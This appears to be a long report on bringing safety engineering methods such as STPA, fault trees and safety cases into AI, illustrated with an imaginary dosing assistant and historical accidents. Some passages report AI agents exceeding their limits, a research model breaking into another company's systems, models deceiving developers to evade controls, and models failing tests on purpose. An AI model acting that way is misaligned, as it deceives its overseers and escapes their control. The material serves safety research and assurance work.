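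The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the classic example of the danger of having no independent safeguard. It could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired when the target was out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose. An older model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that cut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

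Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. In two of the accidents, at a Texas hospital, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. Investigators later found the same bug in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but hurt nobody, because the interlocks worked.

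A company can use a sound safety method merely to reassure itself. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 did a hazard analysis, but according to Leveson and Turner's 1993 investigation, which Kroll and colleagues cite, its fault tree left out software errors and assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy.

Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests puts the protection inside the most complicated part of the system. The comparison with radiotherapy machines has limits, because an interlock on such a machine only has to check whether the target is in place, while no switch can detect whether an answer about chemistry will help a poisoner. The comparison applies more directly to AI agents, because ordinary code can limit which files an agent may change or which computers it may contact, whatever the model has learned.

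The 2024 criticism is also slightly out of date. Kroll and colleagues include filters and guardrails, which are separate from the model they check, among the usual AI safety methods of 2026. But a filter is often another trained model, and developers test it in much the same way. If the two models learned from similar data, one cleverly worded request may get past both, which would be a common-cause failure. Researchers have also started writing safety cases for AI, though these have faults too.

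### Near misses

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

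The aviation industry had already learned this lesson from a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic can now send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's staff remove the names, enter the account in a public database and send out an alert if the danger seems urgent. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports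 it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Dobbe recommends reporting systems for AI and says that when people don't use them, it is usually because the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear the information will be used against someone. Kroll and colleagues also take aviation as a model. They argue that, without protection for people who report, safety culture depends on voluntary promises that commercial incentives routinely undermine.

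Aviation's incident databases inspired AI researchers to build the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. But its entries come mostly from news reports, so it mainly records events that have already hurt or embarrassed somebody. A near miss inside a company does not appear unless the company or an employee discloses it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of its definition covers incidents that have already caused harm. The definition also includes one category closer to a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

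Copying the aviation scheme would also be awkward. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so competitors could probably guess which one a report described even with the names removed.

Technology companies do study their own near misses when the danger is an outage. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its practitioners review each failure without blaming individuals and give each service an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company is supposed to delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can override the rule, but they have to explain the decision afterwards.

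Large technology companies already employ a kind of reliability engineer, who can sometimes delay a launch. These engineers work to prevent outages and data loss, which directly cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues think companies may need regulation to motivate them to prevent dangers that mainly affect outsiders.

### How far the word "safety" has stretched

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) approach the problem through language. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how the meanings of words about harm gradually widen. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Psychologists later extended it to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder acts, including unintentional ones.

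Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science and industrial standards, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the term "safety" has expanded to cover other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and less severe ones, such as harm to emotional wellbeing. They quote government bodies that count biased outputs and threats to democracy as safety issues, and researchers who want to add mental health to safety benchmarks.

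Defining "safety" more broadly makes assessors look for harms they might have missed, and it could force the writer of a safety case to say exactly which harms the case covers. But Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become "operationally meaningless". A company can also more easily present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the broader definition is good or bad overall.

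The paper uses quotations chosen to illustrate how the meaning of "safety" changed, but does not count how often writers used the word in each sense. It also attributes the change largely to AI itself, which can cause harms that older machines could not. It is therefore weaker evidence than critics might want for the claim that "safety" no longer names anything measurable.

Those who want more system safety in AI disagree about what "safety" should cover. Khlaaf wants to keep the terms apart. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argues that looser standards are weakening long-established principles of safety engineering. Dobbe, however, treats discrimination by police as a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby want "safety" to keep its traditional meaning but include unemployment and mistrust of institutions among the risks to analyse. Kroll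 and colleagues include racial bias but reject questions about existential risk from future AI.

Broadening the meaning of "safety" complicates hazard analysis in practice. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA on technologies where people agree about what is unsafe. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but they don't agree on how much a chatbot may influence its users' opinions. An analyst can still proceed by listing the particular losses to prevent, which makes the broad meaning of "safety" matter less.

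### What AI safety researchers borrowed

Assurance specialists were thinking about AI long before the present boom. In 1988, Rushby wrote a report for NASA on assuring AI software, and Bloomfield co-wrote a paper on licensing intelligent software.

People worried about advanced AI also borrowed the term "safety engineering" early. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued against trying to make machines into moral agents. They called for a new science of safety engineering, which would build systems with human-friendly values that they could be proved to keep even while improving themselves. This proposal had more to do with what researchers now call alignment than with the daily work of a safety engineer, who would also ask what happens if the mathematical guarantee about the machine's goals turns out to be wrong.

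In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who had both worked in risk analysis, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI and added the points at which people could intervene. No such AI existed, so they had no design to examine and no failure data. They took the branches of the tree from earlier writing on the subject, so it could organise existing worries but was unlikely to reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of.

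Borrowing from safety engineering became more common in the 2020s. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites Leveson's textbook, her accident model and a 1984 work on system safety in buying aircraft. The safety engineering chapter in Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), also covers rare disasters and "black swans", events that almost nobody could have predicted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) has a section on safety engineering. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, described safety and reliability engineering as particularly relevant to AI.

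These methods were therefore known in the field, but it is harder to establish whether researchers used them. The best evidence comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review of the risks that AI safety papers address and the remedies they propose.

They searched two large indexes of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished the search on 1 November 2023, with 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

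Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety work and covers far more than existential risk. The papers they found do cover a wide range of topics, including monitoring, misunderstood requirements, safe control of robots, and methods for working out a system's safety requirements.

The details make it harder to defend the field against Dobbe. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images, and the most common contribution was an experimentally tested algorithm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's comparison of this work to reliability engineering is fair, but it also supports the complaint that researchers concentrate on the reliability of a component. Similar aims do not show that the researchers used hazard analysis or had read about it.

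The review's selection rules affect the answer through both what they include and what they exclude. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine-learning research whose authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The reviewers excluded papers on very specific applications that offered no broader lessons. Safety engineers believe that hazards depend on the application, so this rule probably removed some of the work most like theirs. The review also left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, so it isn't evidence of whether the part of the field most worried about catastrophe neglected safety engineering.

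A footnote in *What Is AI Safety?* lists thirteen works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, eleven of them from 2018 or later. The list is not meant to be complete, but it suggests that the connection was unusual until fairly recently.

### The case against a merger

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be a mistake to make AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which is one possible remedy if researchers have neglected that discipline. They are happy for AI researchers to learn from safety engineers, but they object to defining the field by engineering methods.

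They first argue that if "branch of safety engineering" means only that the research aims to prevent harm, the word "engineering" adds nothing. If it means the research must use engineering methods, the definition excludes work that most people consider central. Their examples include philosophical arguments that an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license developers according to how much computing power they use for training.

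They also expect that, under such a definition, funders would pass over useful research because it did not look like engineering, and governments would consult engineers but ignore others who knew how to reduce harm. They are especially concerned about autonomous AI that pursues its own goals, because they see no analogue for it in traditional safety engineering.

The argument works against a narrow, technical idea of engineering, but Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues have a much broader one. In Leveson's approach, a licensing rule is a control on the system, and the analysis includes regulators as well as operators. Arguing that machines might seek power could also count as identifying a hazard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves allow that research on AI systems learning the wrong goals is a kind of hazard identification. They would probably reply that a discipline broad enough to include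 all this is no longer distinctively engineering.

They want funders to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. A good hazard analysis could do well by that standard, so their argument doesn't justify neglecting system safety.

### Which charges survive

The criticism about near misses is the strongest, because the public databases depend largely on news reports and AI has no established equivalent of NASA's reporting scheme. However, neither Dobbe nor Kroll and colleagues measured how many near misses go unreported.

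Critics are also right that much technical work studies the model instead of the system. The review's counts support this, although the reviewers draw a more favorable conclusion. The criticism about choosing tests before hazards is plausible but has narrower evidence, mainly the Seoul commitments and the 2024 frameworks. Developers no longer rely on red-teaming and fine-tuning alone, but the filters and other safeguards they have added need assurance too. The complaint about the word "safety" is the weakest, because the critics also stretch its meaning.

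Unfamiliarity with safety engineering explains less of what AI safety researchers overlook than it once did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management from problems where people apparently agree on what to do but implement it badly. More reading would help with the conflicts, but fixing poor implementation requires people who have done the work before, or managers willing to pay for it.

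## What does hazard analysis find when it is applied to AI?

Since 2022, several small teams have tried hazard analysis on AI, mostly with STPA. They found many ways for things to go wrong that a test of the model alone would miss. But the findings may not have been new, and a few sensible people might have reached them without a formal method.

### STPA on a dosing assistant

STPA has four steps, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes from the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas. The steps are easiest to follow on an ordinary product, so suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood. Too much can damage the kidneys and hearing. The model reads the patient's record and suggests a dose, a doctor decides what to prescribe, and a nurse gives the injection.

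This hospital is imaginary. The nearest real case is in *From Silos to Systems*, where three analysts spent February to August 2023 applying STPA to software that learns by trial and error how much insulin to inject. The software was still at the research stage, so they did not consider how anyone would use it in practice.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. Here, the losses are injury to a patient from the drug and injury from an infection because the treatment was too weak. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a patient receiving more gentamicin than their kidneys can clear. They restate this hazard as a constraint that no patient may receive more than their kidneys can clear.

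In the second step, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of everyone and everything that gives orders, with arrows down for commands and arrows up for feedback. The hospital's pharmacy committee sets dosing rules for the model, the model advises the doctor, the doctor instructs the nurse, and the nurse treats the patient. The laboratory sends the results of kidney function blood tests to the patient's record, where both the model and the doctor can read them. The diagram can already expose problems, such as a missing arrow from the ward back to the pharmacy committee, which means the committee will not learn that doctors keep overriding the model.

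**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask four standard questions. The model's suggestion might give these answers:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The model suggests nothing for a patient with a severe infection, and the doctor waits |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The model suggests a full dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing |
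| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model suggests the next dose before this morning's kidney test is back |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The model keeps suggesting daily doses after the infection has cleared |

They repeat this for the committee's rules, the doctor's prescription and the nurse's injection. Even this small system produces sixteen questions, and most have several answers.

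**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Now the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. Take the third row. The laboratory's computer might lose the result, which is a plain failure. But the same thing can happen when nothing fails:

- At six in the morning a nurse takes blood. The laboratory promises results within four hours.
- At eight the model suggests a dose from the newest result in the record, as its designers specified. That result is yesterday's, and it is normal.
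- The doctor knows about the morning's blood test and assumes the suggestion reflects it. The dose agrees with the hospital's guideline for the kidney function on the screen, so the doctor prescribes it.
- At nine the nurse gives the injection. At ten the laboratory reports, on time, that the patient's kidneys began to fail overnight.

Everyone followed the rules, and the software worked as specified. A more accurate model would not have helped, because the test result it needed did not exist yet. The hospital could show the age of the test next to each suggestion, or have the model wait while a test is pending. Waiting could delay treatment for a severe infection, though, so the analysts would have to repeat the analysis with that change included.

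### What the older methods catch and miss

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analyst lists the possible failures and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number". If the dosing model suggests ten times the right amount, the scores might be 9, 3 and 4, which makes 108. If the model suggests nothing, they might be 5, 6 and 2, which makes 60, so the hospital should work on the overdose first.

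The old blood test might never get onto this list, because the model did not fail at anything its designers had asked of it.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, and the analyst joins its possible causes with "and" and "or". Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). For example, a patient gets an overdose if either the model suggests too high a dose *and* the doctor misses it, *or* the nurse misreads the prescription. A "minimum cut set" is a combination of causes that is enough to produce the event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two.

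Analysts can put probabilities on the tree. Suppose the model suggests too high a dose once in 1,000 times, the doctor misses one such error in 10, and the nurse misreads one prescription in 20,000. The chance of an overdose is then roughly 1/1,000 × 1/10 + 1/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. But a doctor who has seen hundreds of good suggestions may stop checking them, and the tree's structure doesn't show this. If the doctor approves everything, the risk is seven times higher.

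The main criticism of these methods is that they don't prompt an analyst to think of the old blood test, though an analyst who has already thought of it can add it to a table or a fault tree. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, add that fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of an AI system gradually.

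STPA has the opposite weakness, because it produces scenarios without estimating how likely they are, so it gives little help in deciding which to fix first. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy machine, the team chose scenarios based on the local department's interest in them and admitted that the choice was subjective.

Engineers therefore often combine methods. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found eleven studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA.

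### Code and pictures

OpenAI carried out one of the earliest hazard analyses of a large language model on Codex, its code-writing model. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) tested the model's abilities before looking for hazards, the reverse of the usual order. Khlaaf later criticized AI developers for testing models without defining where they would operate, but the team tested Codex first because nobody knew even roughly what it could do or how it would fail, whereas engineers who analyse an aircraft start with that knowledge. The tests showed, for example, that Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four.

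The team then rated each hazard with a scheme adapted from a US military standard. Severity ran from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had to widen the severity definitions because the standard ones did not cover harms such as manipulation or discrimination.

They published a simplified sample of three hazards. One was that Codex might help someone build a weapons system, which they rated 1E because the model could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. The other two were that it might write code that encodes bias, and that it might add new bugs when a programmer's own code had bugs. Both were rated 2B, which in the team's scheme means "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately." The team expected controls such as usage policies and security tools to lower both to 2C, which senior managers may accept. But nobody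 had yet tested that judgement, and in the same paper they call the effect of the controls on these ratings an open question.

The 1E rating is also dated, because it depended on what Codex could not do in 2022, and companies now give coding agents write access to whole codebases. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this and wanted developers to repeat the evaluation as models improved.

Rismani and colleagues tried FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image model that professional artists might use. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who built or evaluated such models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with content filters, and using the finished product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

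FMEA produced 47 failure modes over the three stages, and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. The equal counts mean little because the lists were not exhaustive and the lead author did both analyses. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalized groups, so the product might not understand artists from those groups. Only STPA identified a scenario in which the team responsible for ethics sends its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them.

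Rismani and colleagues thought both findings were new, but they counted a problem as new if they had not seen it in published work or the press. Late requirements are familiar to people who have worked in large companies. Many of the other hazards, such as sexual images of real people, were already well known.

### Agents inside an AI company

Mylius analyzed a published scenario in which an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness work on its internal research and wants to stop confidential code from leaking. Mylius listed 18 hazards, pursued one of them, and examined four unsafe control actions in detail as illustrations.

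Some of the causes the hazard analysis found were technical, such as a defect in a safeguard and a lack of feedback on whether the safeguard had worked. It also found human and organisational causes that no test of the model would reveal. For example, managers might want urgent research finished despite a security alarm, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.

Mylius compared the hazard analysis with the published safety argument for the same scenario. That argument was never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

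Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar setting, a coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They had no access to a real company, so they built a generic one from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods, one of which checks a plan for missing pieces and found about 50. The documents named someone who could widen a deployment, but nobody who could narrow it, nobody with the power to pause or restrict a system, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may well have people in these roles, but an outsider can't verify that from the public documents. STPA and the third method pointed to slower problems. A correct intervention can still come too late, and everyday working habits can weaken safeguards.

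Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a set of prompts to help analysts with step 4. For each part of a control loop, such as the controller or its sensors, the prompts suggest how AI in particular could cause trouble. They cover only a simple loop and leave out self-modifying systems and groups of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers groups. The failure modes it describes include errors that cascade from one agent to the next and "monoculture collapse", a common-cause failure in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses.

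Real incidents give some support to analysing the whole system. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 reports of agents exceeding their limits and found that the agent's surroundings let the forbidden action take effect in 20 of them. Such cases are overrepresented in the reports, because an attempt that the surroundings block is much less likely to be reported. The finding still suggests that permissions and barriers deserve as much study as the agent's behaviour.

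### Putting numbers on the danger

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to estimate how likely a disaster is, which STPA does not do. Analysts break the disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. They use fault trees to find causes and event trees to follow consequences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an event tree as a map of the possible outcomes of a single initiating event. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was a 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator.

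According to the same workshop report, the classical version suits AI badly because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by starting from features of the AI system instead of a list of known failures. The four groups of features are what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of the world it could affect. For the dosing assistant, an assessor would ask, for example, whether the model can enter a dose into the prescribing system or only display it. The assessor then traces paths from each feature to a harm, estimates likelihood and severity, and records the reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. The results go into a "risk report card".

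This makes the search more systematic, but the probabilities still come largely from judgement, and errors in them multiply. If a path to disaster has four steps and the assessor's estimate for each is three times too low, the final estimate is 81 times too low.

The approach is more promising where people have seen the steps before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to criminals and spies who use AI in cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues point out that security specialists already have a standard breakdown of how attacks proceed and decades of data on them. They found neither for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, which has never happened, so they abandoned probabilities and used STPA.

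### Did anyone act on the results?

There is little sign that these analyses changed an AI product. Mylius worked from documents, as did Carlucci and colleagues, and neither study had a company that had agreed to fix what it found. Rismani and colleagues offered their image study only as a proof of concept. Khlaaf and colleagues worked inside OpenAI and recommended many controls, from limiting how fast customers could use Codex to highlighting the code it had written. However, their paper does not show which of these controls resulted from the hazard analysis.

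The clearest exception is a small one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. Its developers applied STPA to the tool itself and found, for example, that it might email a report that still had unresolved errors, or that someone might steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. They turned the hazards into 29 principles and tied each one to a specific check in the code. It must have helped that the same people developed the tool, analysed it and had the power to change it.

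Mylius cites a more impressive result from Google, although it concerns the reliability of online services, not AI safety. Two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months and found several defects. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is at least based on comparing the method's findings with real incidents.

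Interviews give some idea of why AI companies had not adopted these methods. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained FMEA and STPA to each participant and discussed how they might apply them. The participants liked the structure, since their existing practice was often improvised. Many were somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar to them.

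They also saw difficulties. It is hard to list the functions of a large model, because it has no separate parts that correspond to them. Several asked how either method could work on a model with no defined use or with hundreds of uses. Teams that assess risks may lack the power to act on what they find. One product manager thought "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person into these companies", and that person sounds much like a safety engineer.

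These were first impressions from the summer of 2022, and nobody in the study had to finish an analysis by a deadline. An earlier, smaller study that Rismani and colleagues cite had less favorable results. Researchers interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

### Is it better than brainstorming?

No controlled trial appears to have compared STPA, or any of these methods, with unstructured brainstorming about an AI system. According to Mylius, AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. These companies need to know how much more STPA would find than their workshops already do.

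The closest experiment compared structured methods with each other on ordinary machines. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups and had each group analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a different method each time. They counted the software safety requirements that the groups produced:

| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average time |
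|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA did better than FMEA, but much of its lead came from the extra time students spent on it. Per minute, it produced only about 10% more. The shares are portions of what the students wrote down, so they don't measure how many real dangers all of them missed. Most of the students also had little experience of safety analysis.

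Other comparisons are mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that found STPA preferable and one of automatic car brakes that found strengths and weaknesses in every method. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA against two other methods for analysing whole systems in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. STPA identified the most risks, but the methods showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy or consistency.

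A fair test of STPA on AI would not be expensive. Two teams could spend the same number of hours listing hazards in the same product, one with STPA and one without, and outsiders could judge the lists without knowing which team wrote each. Better still, the outsiders could wait a year and check which of the incidents that had occurred were on each list.

### How much depends on the analyst

Competent analysts can get different results from STPA, so the choice of analyst matters. Hulme and colleagues tested whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and found weak to moderate consistency for all three methods. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could find different hazards in the same documents. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and think the benefit is that others can at least inspect the judgements.

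This also weakens some of the evidence in STPA's favour. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, STPA came closest of four methods to a benchmark analysis. But a different person applied each method, so STPA may have come closest because its analyst was the most skilled.

Using several analysts seems to help. Dallat and Salmon studied a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* and found that individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. Experts who reviewed the "false alarms" thought some might be real risks missing from the benchmark. Mylius's analysis had one author, and one person led the image study, so both probably missed a good deal.

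Experience may matter as well, but the trials on AI provide little evidence about it. Khlaaf was a system safety engineer when she worked on Codex. Rismani and colleagues noted that none of them had ten years in safety engineering and that expert practitioners could have improved their analysis. Mylius thinks someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, but does not estimate how long it would take an AI researcher. Nobody seems to have compared what system safety engineers and AI researchers find when they analyze the same AI product.

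## Do the safety cases written for AI meet the standard of the industries they come from?

A hazard analysis lists things that could go wrong. A safety case is the engineers' argument, usually made to a regulator, that they have dealt with those hazards. AI researchers and companies have been drafting safety cases since 2024, and specialists from the older industries have begun to check their work.

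### From reactors to tall buildings

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). All three authors work at the University of York, whose researchers developed much of the craft of writing safety cases.

Safety cases suit what the British call goal-setting regulation, in which the government states what a plant's owner must achieve and the owner has to explain why this plant, on this site, achieves it. A prescriptive rule might instead specify how thick a pipe must be. The owner usually knows the plant better than any inspector does, but also wants to open it, so somebody else has to read the case.

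In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government issued regulations in 1992 that required offshore operators to write safety cases too. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

In these industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design. They keep revising the case until the plant is dismantled or the aircraft is scrapped.

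### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For example, the imaginary hospital whose language model suggests doses of gentamicin might claim that the model will never lead a doctor to prescribe more of the drug than the patient's kidneys can clear. As evidence, it might report that the model stayed within the dosing guideline on the records of 2,000 past patients.

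The argument has to connect good results on old records to the safety of future patients. It needs at least three assumptions: that future patients will resemble past ones, that the guideline is right, and that the kidney test in the record still describes the patient's kidneys when the nurse gives the injection. The third is false for a patient whose kidneys failed overnight. A reviewer could easily miss that if shown only the claim and the results on old records, but can object to the assumption if it is written down. The hospital might then narrow its claim to patients with no test pending.

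Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and references to test results and other data at the bottom. According to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

### AI researchers adopt the idea

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, one of the founding papers on safety cases for AI. It sorts the arguments a developer might make into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust.

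Later that year Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* through the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both groups recommended safety cases partly because of their record in other industries. Clymer's group mentioned their use in six British industries, and Buhl's mentioned nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year. Its researchers then helped write templates and sketches. One shows how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, and another that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model that tried to misbehave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report* took its definition from the two founding papers. Within about a year, a small group of writers had settled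 what much of the AI field meant by the term.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues think this work is valuable and praise the rigour of its tests, but they object that its writers took the safety case's name and reputation without most of its techniques. If the AI version leaves out what nuclear and aviation engineers do, the record of those industries is no reason to trust it. That seems right, although a new method could still be good on its own merits, which its supporters would have to demonstrate separately.

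Clymer's group wrote mainly about decisions to deploy a model, with each safety case covering a "deployment window". They said that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training, but did not develop the idea. Feakins and colleagues complain that when the argument begins at release, the developer ends up arguing that a system is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it at the end of development.

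Aerospace engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but an aircraft is not safe to fly merely because it did not crash in testing. Its safety comes from decisions that people made throughout its design. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include whether to filter information about weapons out of the training data, and whether to build a new kind of model if its reasoning will be harder to read. A full safety case would also cover what the developer does from release until it retires the model.

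Later work from the AI Security Institute (Hilton et al., 2025) does discuss development, but it implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. The York team suggests the opposite, because a careless organisation can do more damage with a more capable system. The York team also dislikes the idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions early in training affect everything that follows.

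An incident in July 2026 supports this part of the critique. The model mainly responsible for breaking into another company's systems was an OpenAI research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A developer that wrote safety cases only for releases would not have written one for that model.

The cyberattack template attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues consider this a basic error. If, for example, the evidence were that the model failed 50 hacking tasks, the argument would have to explain why those tasks represent all the attacks that matter, why the testers' prompts brought out the model's full ability, and why the model was not failing on purpose. All three are difficult to show, so leaving them out makes the case look much stronger than it is.

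This is one faulty link in one template, and it does not show how common the error is.

Clymer's group suggested that reviewers read each safety case alongside a risk case, in which someone else argues that the system is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

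But the two proposals differ more than their shared name suggests. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a review of a military aircraft accident, made the older one. He wanted the people responsible for an aircraft to write about its risks instead of its safety. Clymer's group wanted an opponent to write about the risks, so the Ministry's decision on Haddon-Cave's idea is weak evidence of whether an opponent would help.

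**Safety cases written for AI are weakly linked to risk assessment.** In the older industries, a safety case comes out of a long process of risk management. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate and reduce the risk from each, and record what remains. A named person, the risk owner, then either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection.

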